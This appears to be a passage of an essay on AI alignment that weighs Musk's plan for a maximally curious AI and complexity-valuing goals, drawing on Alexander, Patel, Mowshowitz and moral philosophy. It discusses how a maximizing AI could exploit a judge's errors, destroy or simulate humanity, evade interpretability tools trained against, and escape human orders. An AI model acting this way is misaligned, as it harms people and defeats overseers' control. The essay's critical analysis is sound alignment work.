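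A defender can reply that an incomplete human standard may still exclude the worst cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect measure doesn't always lead to bad results. A judge that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks everything correctly. Errors are a problem mainly when they favour the options that optimization finds. Even a crude judge should be able to reject noise, encrypted zeros and hash records. A designer could also use the judge only as a veto, so that the AI gains nothing by scoring higher than it needs to pass.

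How well a veto works depends on how hard the AI searches. If the judge wrongly accepts one worthless option in a million and the AI considers a billion worthless options, about a thousand will pass. If any of those offers more progress than every worthwhile option, as revealing a secret key easily could, the AI will choose it. The reply is therefore convincing for a system that picks from a modest number of tasks in a simulator, but much less convincing for an AI that maximizes. Even then, whatever passed the veto would probably resemble something people care about. A novel written from a secret key might give someone pleasure, but only if the AI had a reason to keep people around to read it.

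## Whether a curious AI would keep humanity because it is interesting

Musk expects a curious AI to keep people around, and perhaps even help them spread, because it would find them interesting. His argument depends only on what interests the AI, so nobody would have to program human values into it or teach it what people find interesting.

### Musk's argument from 2023 to 2026

Musk made the argument in live Twitter discussions around the launch of xAI in July 2023, offering curiosity as an alternative to programming an AI with morality. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's main reason, that anyone who tries to program morality has to ask "whose morality". People disagree deeply about religion, punishment and what the rich owe the poor. An AI that permanently enforced one group's answers could also end moral progress, just as an AI built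 by slaveholders might have preserved slavery forever. Curiosity seems more neutral, since people of almost every creed can want to know how the universe works.

Musk also doubts that people could control an AI far more intelligent than they are. If they can't control it or agree on what to tell it, their best option may be to give it a goal that doesn't require such agreement and gives it a reason to keep them around. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports Musk's view that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. That is plausible. Mars, for example, has volcanoes and dry riverbeds, but as far as anyone knows it has never had languages or legal systems.

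Musk's other reason for avoiding programmed morality is that a description of good behaviour also describes its opposite, so a small error might turn a good AI into an evil one. He calls this the Waluigi problem, after a video game character, the reverse of the hero Luigi. Alexander is sceptical. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he found that it refused to say anything good about Hitler. This was an informal test of one chatbot, but he also points out that the problem, if real, would affect curiosity just as much, because training an AI to prefer cities to moon dust would risk producing one that preferred moon dust.

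Elon Musk gave a longer version of the argument in *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He added that understanding the universe requires the spread of intelligence. Nobody can understand the universe without existing, and he thinks understanding takes intelligence and probably consciousness. By this argument, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would increase the amount and variety of intelligence and make it last longer. It would also want humanity to expand, because it would be curious about where humanity will go.

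Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans are three different aims. Understanding the universe gives some support to spreading intelligence, since more minds can run more telescopes and check more theories. But it gives little support to spreading humans, because Musk expects humans to have less than one percent of all intelligence at some point if current trends continue. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the goal doesn't require humans if any mind can do the understanding. Humanity's survival would still depend on the AI finding humans interesting.

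Musk repeated the argument in his October 2026 conversation with Isaacson, recorded on 6 August. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that an AI curious about the universe and life may prefer to see humanity keep developing and reach several planets. He also applied the idea to the possibility that we live in a simulation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes his reasoning that whoever runs simulations will cut the boring ones short, so "the most important thing is just don't be boring".

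In some interviews Musk asks for more than curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. In an interview transcribed on Cockatoo, he says developers should try to make sure an AI cares about humanity and wants people to be happy. According to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), by December 2026 he wanted to give AI the American values of free thought and free action, though he acknowledged that much of the world doesn't share them. An AI with these values might well protect people, but it would do so whether or not it found them interesting. Choosing the values also means deciding whose morality to use, which the goal of curiosity was supposed to avoid.

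### Rocks and other alternatives

When Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that humans may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into, which is the comparison that matters to a maximizer. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizards would be. Even if they are, the lizards might interest the AI more after it had studied people for a thousand years.

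Musk answers that robots would be copies of one another. He argues that removing humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in their number, and the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity. He is right that another copy of a familiar robot would teach the AI very little. But Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its robots different from each other. It could probably make them much more varied than people, who all have the same body plan and any two of whose genomes differ at only about one position in a thousand.

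An AI might also be interested in the wrong part of humanity. In a deliberately silly example, Alexander imagines an AI discovering that fingerprints are the least predictable thing about people, while their cooking can be predicted from a few taste receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. People who call humanity interesting usually have its art, science and personal relationships in mind, but an AI that learned about people from scratch might find these easy to predict.

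Musk also moves between two goals with opposite implications for humanity. An AI whose goal is to *have* a complete understanding of the universe can make its task easier by removing whatever is hard to understand. Mowshowitz observes that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An AI whose goal is to *keep learning*, like Schmidhuber's agent, would have no reason to simplify the universe this way. xAI's stated mission of understanding the universe fits either goal.

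### Specimens, scans and simulations

Suppose that an AI does find humans more interesting than anything it could put in their place. Alexander's short reply is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which rarely ends well for the flies. What an AI would need to keep depends on what it wants to know:

| What the AI wants to know | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| How human bodies and brains work | A few thousand people to dissect, or detailed scans |
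| What people have done so far | A record |
| How people behave under given conditions | A captive sample, or simulations |
| What this particular humanity will do next if left alone | A living, free civilization |

Only the last question gives the AI a reason to leave people in peace. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run many crude simulations along with a few detailed ones. People in the crude simulations could be as simple as the inhabitants of the computer game SimCity, whom he describes as bundles of preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether simulated humans would be conscious, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care.

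A defender of Musk can answer that a simulation would not reveal what humanity will actually do. Small errors in describing eight billion people would grow, as they do in weather forecasts, so the simulated history would soon diverge from the real one. But scientists usually want to know what happens in general, and real history is only one sample. It contains a single first industrial revolution, which began in Britain, so it gives little idea of how likely such a revolution was. A million simulated histories would give a better estimate, even if none of them matched the real one.

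The AI might also have to avoid contact with a civilization it was observing, because giving any help, even a cure for cancer, would change the result.

Musk's comparison with chimpanzees shows that curiosity gives little protection unless people also care what happens to the animals. When Patel remarked that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for them and chosen not to exterminate them. Yet conservationists class chimpanzees as endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. American researchers, who were certainly curious about chimpanzees, infected captive ones with hepatitis for decades. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, stopped supporting invasive experiments on chimpanzees only in 2015.

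### How long the interest would last

Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. According to Alexander, once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might also lose interest in human happiness once it had learned how happy people behave. Schmidhuber's agent would lose interest if it found nothing new.

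A calculation with invented numbers shows how the timing works. Suppose that an AI learns from humanity at a rate proportional to what it still doesn't know, and that this unknown part halves every 50 years. Suppose also that it could use the same resources for something else, which would always teach it one percent as much per year as humanity did at the start. The AI switches when

2^(−*t*/50) = 0.01, so *t* = 50 × log₂ 100 ≈ 332 years.

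So this AI does better by keeping humanity for about 330 years. It switches once it has learned 99 percent of what there was to learn. The table shows how the date of the switch changes with the two assumptions.

| Time for the unknown part to halve | Alternative yields 10% of the initial rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 166 years | 332 years | 498 years |
| 5 years | 17 years | 33 years | 50 years |
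| 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |

Making the alternative ten times less informative delays the switch by 166 years in the top row, but an AI that learned ten times faster would switch 299 years earlier in the middle column. The speed of learning is a serious problem for Musk's argument because he expects AI to be vastly more intelligent than people. The calculation also assumes that the alternative never improves. If the AI's technology made the alternative twice as informative every 50 years, the AI would switch after 166 years instead of 332.

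Musk's remarks about simulations raise the same difficulty. If whoever runs a simulation ends it when it becomes boring, its inhabitants are safe only while they stay interesting. Musk tells people not to be boring, but they can't surprise an observer who already knows how they respond to everything.

### Whether suffering would do as well

A curious AI would have no particular reason to want people to be happy, even while it found them interesting. Alexander suggests it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Shin compares Musk's plan to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a computer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors for entertainment or revenge.

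A curious AI could do something similar without being cruel, because some facts about suffering are hard to learn any other way. In 1945, 36 volunteers in Minnesota went half-starved for nearly six months so that researchers could learn how to treat famine victims. The researchers asked for volunteers because they thought it wrong to starve people without their consent. An AI that valued only understanding would ask for consent only if doing so improved the data. A world run by such an AI would be very different from the "age of plenty" that Musk says he wants.

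Musk puts some of his hope in truthfulness, since an AI can't discover new physics if it deceives itself. Patel replied that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also made real discoveries, so being honest about physics doesn't guarantee good values. Musk answered that people trapped in a system will do their physics within it, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, a rocket engineer who wanted to go to the Moon. But thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building von Braun's V-2 rockets, and his interest in space didn't prevent their deaths. Mowshowitz adds that such regimes were content for their physicists to care only about getting rockets to fly, as long as those in charge chose the targets.

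### Whether training can produce curiosity

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI curious in the first place. Alexander imagines Musk rewarding an AI for every curious-looking action until it passes every test. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune. Several different goals would produce this behaviour:

- The AI may want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on those that interest people. Once powerful enough, it could empty the solar system and be certain that it had missed nothing.
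- It may be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It may be drawn to complexity as information theory measures it. Humans beat moon rocks by this standard, but random noise beats humans.

A fourth possibility is an AI that has a quite different goal and explores because knowledge is useful. None of the four would stand out during training, when the AI has no power to empty a solar system and nobody offers it a choice between people and noise.

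Musk proposes to train AI against reality, because nobody can fool physics. A badly designed rocket will explode whatever its designer claims. Such tests are a good way to check whether an AI's beliefs about rockets are true, but they can't show what the AI would use rockets for. Patel also pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done.

Musk's other suggestion is more relevant. He wants xAI to build "debuggers" that can trace a mistake or an attempt at deception through an AI's internal workings to its origin in training, and he praises Anthropic's work on this. Such tools might let researchers see an AI's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. But the tools would have to distinguish an AI that wants to see how people live from one that wants a complete catalogue of them, which may be harder than detecting a lie.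 Mowshowitz suspects that Musk would train an AI on what such tools detect in its thinking, which Mowshowitz calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". An AI trained this way may learn to think in ways the tools don't detect.

Alexander accepts that anyone trying to give an AI a goal faces this problem, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Developers can practise making AIs follow orders with products people already use, and correct their mistakes before the AIs become dangerous. It is less clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do, so developers might not get the same practice. Many researchers also hope that a slightly superhuman AI will help to make its successors safe, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects. An AI that is not quite curious in the right way may also be unusually dangerous, because it could dissect people to learn about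 them.

He concludes that Musk should first build an AI that follows orders, then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey. Musk answers that orders will stop working anyway once AI is intelligent enough, and he told Patel that even an uncertain attempt to give it the right mission is better than none. This defence is reasonable if people are going to build such an AI regardless. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects that premise and says that people can call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

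### Novelty, lost history and the cost of one planet

The best reply to the argument from fading interest is that people keep inventing things, so there is always more to learn about them. Suppose, in the calculation above, that the AI always learns at least two percent as much per year from new inventions and customs as it learned from humanity at the start. The alternative yields one percent, so the AI never switches. If new inventions and customs yield only half a percent, the AI switches after about 380 years instead of 330. Continued creativity therefore protects humanity only if it keeps people more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same resources, including designing new creatures.

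This reply does at least favour living people over records of them, because a record can't invent anything. But it protects the population rather than its individual members. If young people produce more surprises than old ones, the AI might have no reason to help anyone live longer. It might also keep people in whatever conditions made them most inventive, even if they would choose different ones.

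Musk's point about lost information gives the AI a reason to be careful. It can't know in advance which facts about humanity it will want later, and it can't recover them once it has destroyed the evidence. However, it can avoid the loss by making a record first. By Schmidhuber's estimate of 3 × 10^14 bits per lifetime, eight billion people could record about 2.4 × 10^24 bits. In theory, about a kilogram of DNA could store that much. A full description of everyone's brain might take far more, but would probably still need much less material than keeping everyone alive. The risk of losing information therefore gives the AI a reason to keep people only until it has recorded them. According to 虎嗅网, Musk himself wants backups of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, which would preserve what people knew even if they died out.

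Musk also argues that keeping humanity would take very little of the AI's resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and the galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. But the AI would have a reason to keep humanity only if it valued humanity more than what would replace it. A landlord with a thousand flats could easily let one tenant stay for free, but would still evict them if rent were all that mattered to him. Humanity would also take up a much larger share of the AI's resources at first, when nearly all of its factories and power stations would be on Earth and it would need them to reach anywhere else.

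The reply works better for an AI that gains less from each additional thing of the same kind. After building a trillion robots, it might gain more from keeping some people than from building a few more robots. But each additional person would also add less. If the AI's interest in humanity grew with the logarithm of the population, 8,000 people would be about 39 percent as interesting as eight billion, a population a million times as large. Such an AI would have good reason to keep a sample of humanity but little reason to keep everyone.

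If the AI also cared, even slightly, about people going on with their lives, it would spare everyone, because leaving them the Earth and its sunlight would use very little of its resources. But developers would have to give it that concern separately, because an AI can be curious about people without caring whether they live.

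## Whether complexity is worth anything if nobody benefits from it

An AI that replaced humanity with something it found more interesting might build structures more intricate than any city or forest. Suppose these structures had the organized complexity that Vidal and Delahaye want to preserve and increase, rather than being noise or records of hashes. Whether the result would be good depends on whether anything has value when nobody can see, use or enjoy it. Philosophers argued about this long before there were computers, usually with beauty as their example.

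### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing was good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. Although people call a beautiful landscape good, he thought nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. He suggested that people might believe otherwise because someone can make beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, or care about the growth of knowledge without caring who will have it. Sidgwick expected most people to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that beauty and knowledge are worth pursuing only if they make human life happier or more excellent.

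G. E. Moore (1903) quotes this passage at length and rejects it in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains everything the reader most admires, such as mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets, in perfect proportion. The other is one heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that anyone who could do nothing more valuable would have a duty to produce it. He granted that the case was extreme, that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it, and that in practice greater goods should come first. But if unseen beauty has any value at all, some of what is good lies outside human life.

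Nobody can picture a landscape without picturing it from somewhere, so a reader who prefers the beautiful world may be reacting to the thought of standing in it, even though Moore has ruled out anyone being there. Moore even describes the other world by our reaction to it, as containing whatever disgusts us.

Moore's example also gives little support to the idea that organized complexity is valuable. A world-sized heap of filth could be full of bacteria, fungi and rotting plants, all products of billions of years of evolution. Its logical depth might well match that of the beautiful world, so readers who share Moore's preference are ranking the worlds by beauty. A fairer test of depth would compare two worlds of unreadable numbers, one of which took a trillion times as long to compute, and few people would feel a duty to produce the one that took longer.

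According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things, so he tested for it by imagining the thing alone in a universe. Vidal and Delahaye's examples are less persuasive under this test. They think the last copy of a book matters more than one of a hundred, but the book itself is the same in both cases. A library alone in a universe that will never have readers keeps all its depth, yet many people would feel that it had lost most of what made it worth protecting.

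According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore wrote later in *Principia Ethica* that beauty on its own has little value at most, and possibly none. In *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure. His change of mind doesn't refute his earlier argument. But beauty is a more plausible candidate than complexity for having value when nobody perceives it, so anyone who claims such value for complexity needs a better argument than the one Moore gave up.

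### Whether everything has a little worth

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Moore. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he looks for the most general set of attributes that makes something intrinsically valuable, and concludes that everything has some minimal worth simply as an information object.

Floridi explains the idea with a chess pawn. A pawn consists of data, such as its colour and position, together with the rules for how it moves. The piece of wood is only a placeholder. He thinks we can describe a table, a person or a speck of dust in the same way. In his view, each has a minimal right to persist and flourish, which stronger moral claims can override. People have duties to prevent what he calls entropy, meaning the destruction or corruption of such objects, not the physical disorder discussed earlier.

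Floridi's main argument concerns Mary, a child born brain-dead. Most people think her body deserves respect, even though she can't reason or feel and isn't alive. Floridi argues that theories that base moral standing on reason, feeling or life can't account for this, but his own can.

Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, answers that respect for dead bodies can be explained in other ways. Someone who bases moral standing on reason can say that respect for persons extends to their bodies after death, and perhaps to the bodies of those who would have become persons. Floridi's theory also fails to explain why people show more respect in some cases than in others. They usually bury a stillborn child but rarely a miscarried fetus, even though both, like a rock, are equally information objects.

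Himma adds that a reader could deny that the body is owed respect. He would deny it himself if the alternative were a duty to respect rocks, nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage. The theory seems to require even more, since a set of statements can describe a childless woman's hypothetical son as well as it can describe a real person.

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, argues that respecting something does not show that it has intrinsic value. People respect a flag because of what it stands for, and they take care of someone else's keepsake because of what it means to the owner. Monuments and famous rocks may deserve respect for similar reasons, and even if some of them had intrinsic value, it would not follow that everything does. Brey also argues that the theory values a human being no more than a vat of toxic waste, since both are information objects.

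Floridi's theory allows a partial reply: being an information object is only one source of moral standing, so reason and feeling can give a person additional worth. But as Himma points out, people who reject Floridi's theory can also appeal to reason and feeling. If those properties explain why a person matters more than toxic waste, the worth of information objects as such plays no part in the explanation.

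Even a tiny worth could have large consequences if an AI added it up. A cubic metre of sand with grains half a millimetre across contains roughly nine billion grains. If each grain had a billionth of a person's worth, the sand would be worth as much as about nine people. Floridi doesn't propose adding up worth this way, but an AI that maximized total worth would do so.

Organized complexity avoids the toxic waste problem because it comes in degrees, and a person has far more of it than a vat of chemicals. But Brey's point about respect still applies. The books, museums and works of art that Vidal and Delahaye want to protect all matter to somebody, and that could be the whole reason for protecting them.

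Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, defends a similar ethics but gives intrinsic value to complex systems that organize themselves, such as living things, ecosystems and societies, and not to novels, which don't. He suggests that an alien who knew nothing of human culture would see a novel only as paper with ink on it, and concludes that its value comes from its meaning for readers. So even people who want to base ethics on complexity disagree about whether a book nobody can read has any value of its own.

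Solis argues that complex systems are good in themselves because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. But being necessary for something else is usually a reason to value a thing as a means. Human moral agents also need oxygen, yet nobody thinks a tank of oxygen on a lifeless planet is good in itself.

### A rich society with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a very wealthy, technologically advanced society in which nobody is left to benefit, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Unlike Moore's mountains and rivers, a theme park is built for people, but its rides could keep running perfectly after the last visitor had gone.

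A follower of the early Moore could say that the empty park is still better than rubble. But an AI able to build the park could usually also provide children to enjoy it, and Moore agreed that enjoyment makes a beautiful thing better. If accommodating visitors took half of the AI's resources but made what it built with the other half ten times as valuable, letting them in would produce five times as much value. Believing that unseen things have value therefore justifies an empty universe only if those things are worth nearly as much as seen ones, or if people take up too much room.

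Interestingness seems less open to this objection than complexity, since things are interesting *to* someone. Bostrom considers interestingness as a value in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he also asks whether interesting things could run out. Yudkowsky's argument from the busy beaver problem suggests that there will always be something new to learn, but the value of these discoveries may still be limited.

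We could rank all possible discoveries from most to least interesting. If the second is worth a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth and the *k*th 1/*k*², the whole infinite list is worth only about 1.64 times the first discovery. The first ten account for 94 percent of that, so interesting discoveries effectively run out even though new ones keep appearing. If the *k*th is worth 1/*k* instead, they never run out and the total has no limit, but it grows slowly because each discovery is worth less than the one before. A civilization that has made the first ten needs to make nearly 190 more to double what it has.

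The answer also depends on whether a discovery counts once or every time someone makes it. Humanity could discover only once that the earth goes round the sun, but each child can discover it anew. If what matters is people having interesting experiences, new people can keep having them even after the facts that are new to humanity have become dull.

Recent work on well-being takes this second view. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe a psychologically rich life, full of varied and interesting experiences, as a third kind of good life alongside happy and meaningful ones. The philosopher Lorraine Besser argues that interesting experiences make a life better in their own right, apart from any pleasure in them. These views support the idea that interest is worth having for its own sake, which Schmidhuber and Musk would like. But on these views, the value lies in the life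 of whoever has the experiences. Fascinating theorems that nobody read would add none of this value, however much compression progress an AI had made in proving them, unless the AI itself had experiences.

An experience can also be interesting when its object is not. A drug might make a blank wall seem absorbing, and an AI that valued only interesting experience could give everyone the drug. Moore's account of beauty suggests a way to avoid this. He thought that admiring something beautiful was considerably better if the thing really existed and caused the admiration. Similarly, an interesting experience could be better when there is really something to discover. The object would then matter, but only as part of a whole that includes a person experiencing it.

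### Whether enough complexity brings experience with it

A defender of complexity can reply that a complex enough universe would contain someone who benefits from it. Human brains are among the most complex things we know of, and they are conscious. Perhaps any machinery that is complex enough would have experiences too, even if the AI that built it was only trying to maximize complexity.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers a precise version of this idea. It measures how much the present state of a whole system constrains its past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. For example, if two switches each move every second to the position the other has just had, their present positions fix both of their next positions, which is two bits of information. Cutting the connections and replacing the incoming signals with coin flips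 destroys both bits, because the present positions then carry no information about the next ones. If each switch had kept its own position instead, the cut would have destroyed nothing. For a larger system, integrated information, written Φ, is the amount of information lost under the cut that destroys the least. The current formula is more elaborate, but the theory's central claim is that a system with a higher Φ is more conscious.

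In 2014 Scott Aaronson, one of the researchers who simulated coffee and cream, pointed out that a plain grid of identical logic gates can have a very high Φ. Each gate is connected only to its neighbours, and the grid does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Its Φ keeps rising as the grid gets larger, so according to the theory, a big enough grid would be more conscious than a person. Aaronson considered this a refutation of the theory. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and argued that intuitions about what is conscious should not overrule a theory built on the features of experience.

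The theory remains very controversial. More than a hundred researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience, and its supporters and critics were still arguing over that label in 2025. That year, a large collaboration published a test of the theory against its main rival, using brain recordings from 256 people. The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions. They don't settle whether the grid is conscious, because such experiments rely on people who can report what they see, which a grid can't do. Whether to believe that it is conscious still depends on how far someone trusts the theory over intuition.

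Even if the theory is true, it does little to support the case for organized complexity, because something can be deep without being conscious, and vice versa. Aaronson's grid has a high Φ but a very short description, and it could sit in one unchanging state that takes hardly any computation to produce. A record of a billion hashes is deep, but according to the theory an ordinary computer running the hashes has very little Φ, because Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on which program they run. An AI that maximized depth might therefore produce no experience at all, and one that maximized Φ might fill the universe with grids like Aaronson's.

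The defender could reject integrated information theory and hold that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Some very deep computations, such as a detailed simulation of evolution, would then contain minds. But an AI would run such simulations only if they produced more depth than anything else it could do with the same resources, and hashing is a much simpler way to use computing time. Even if the AI did run them, the minds might not be glad to exist.

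### Intricate misery

A miserable society can have languages, laws, literature and a long history. Its members may know a great deal about their unhappiness and write subtle books about it. An AI that valued only organized complexity would prefer a happy society to this one only if the happy society had more of it.

Vidal and Delahaye offer such a reason in *Universal Ethics*. They hold that pleasure and pain evolved because they help living things survive and reproduce, and so preserve their complexity. Stress makes animals less fit to reproduce, while happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. On this account, hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structural richness. The theory therefore recommends happiness as a means to complexity.

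This fits many ordinary cases. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, so pain does protect people. A person worn down by grief or illness usually learns and creates less. But the connection between suffering and damage comes from how humans evolved, and suffering can occur without the damage. A surgeon could give a patient drugs that prevent movement and memory, but no anaesthetic, and then operate. The patient would be in agony for an hour, then heal normally and remember nothing. The patient would be as effective as before and would have lost no structure, so Vidal and Delahaye's explanation of why hurting people is wrong wouldn't apply.

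Bennett's slow growth law, that a fast process can't make a shallow object deep, makes the problem more general. Suppose we had complete records of two worlds with the same cities, species and books, but with happy people in one and miserable people in the other. If a short, fast program could turn either record into the other, the two would have similar logical depth. In practice, feelings affect what people do, so reversing everyone's feelings would also change much of the history that followed. But an AI that designed its own minds could make them work as hard to escape pain as others do for pleasure, and logical depth would give it no reason to choose minds that work for pleasure instead.

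Vidal and Delahaye could answer that happy minds are more creative and so will add more complexity in future. That is a prediction, like the one behind their preference for democracy over dictatorship, and if it were wrong, they would have to prefer the miserable society.

Solis tries to explain why suffering is bad in terms of complexity itself. He treats it, along with disease, crime and war, as a failure of the relationships that keep a complex system working. Such a system can fail in many more ways than it can work, just as a room has many more untidy arrangements than tidy ones. However, a very orderly system can also produce misery. A prison camp may run to a precise timetable, and a nervous system that transmits pain is working properly.

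An AI that maximized description length would favour unhealthy states of a system over healthy ones if there were more of them. For example, if a system has 2^20 healthy states and 2^40 unhealthy ones, it takes 20 bits to specify one of the healthy states and 40 bits to specify one of the unhealthy ones.

Solis's second safeguard is to promote only "net positive" complexity, which excludes systems that do too much harm to the complexity around them. This gives an AI a reason to destroy a dangerous virus, but no reason to object to a galaxy-wide society whose members are all miserable, as long as it harms nothing outside itself.

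A defender might say instead that suffering contributes something valuable, since there would be no compassion or tragic drama without it. Moore considered a version of this argument. He agreed that compassion for someone's pain is good, but thought the pain was usually bad enough to outweigh it, so that having both was worse than having neither. He denied that an ideal world would need suffering to contain the right feelings about it.

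Moore also thought that pain is a much greater evil than pleasure is a good. If he was right, an AI that ignores feelings is a worse gamble than it seems. Suppose that a miserable life is three times as bad as a happy life is good. A population is then bad on balance if more than a quarter of its members are miserable, even if the rest are happy. An AI that created minds for their complexity alone would have no reason to keep the miserable share below a quarter.

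### When complexity improves a life

Someone can accept these objections and still think that a varied, intricate life is better than a simple one with the same amount of pleasure. Moore's principle of organic unities explains how this could be true. It holds that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. (Nozick's "organic unity" is a different idea.) If a pleasure has value *a* by itself and its object has value *b*, the two together are worth

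*a* + *b* + *c*,

where *c* belongs to the combination. For instance, an intricate piece of music might be worth nothing unheard and the pleasure of a listener worth 2, while the two together are worth 12. The music is then necessary for most of the value but has none by itself.

Moore used this principle against Sidgwick, who had argued that pleasure must be the only good because nothing would be good in a world without it. Moore answered that this conclusion doesn't follow. Pleasure might be necessary for anything else to have value, and other things could still add value once it is present.

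Complexity could work the same way. The table compares how three views rate four worlds, using invented scores for how well people's lives go and how complex the world is. The conditional view adds the complexity score only if lives go well.

| World | Well-being | Complexity | Complexity only | Sum of both | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate and empty | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
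| Intricate and miserable | −5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Simple and happy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Intricate and happy | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

If complexity is the only good, three of the worlds are equally good, and the simple, happy one is the worst. Adding the two scores puts the intricate, happy world first, but it still ranks the empty world above the simple, happy one. If the miserable world's complexity rose from 10 to 12, it would also rank above the simple, happy one. Only the conditional view ranks both happy worlds above the other two, however complex those become.

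The conditional view also has a fault if an AI maximizes it. A world's complexity would count in full even if lives there were barely worth living. A world with a well-being score of 0.1 and a complexity score of 1,000 would score 1,000.1, far more than the intricate and happy one. The AI would therefore make lives just good enough for the complexity to count and put all its other resources into complexity.

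A designer could prevent this by limiting what complexity can add, for example by letting it at most double the value of a good life. The barely good world could then score no more than 0.2, while a simple world with a well-being score of 5 would score at least 5. An AI with this goal would attend to people's well-being first and then make their lives more complex. But its designer would have to specify what makes a life go well, including how much pain matters, whereas Vidal and Delahaye had hoped to derive the importance of happiness from complexity.
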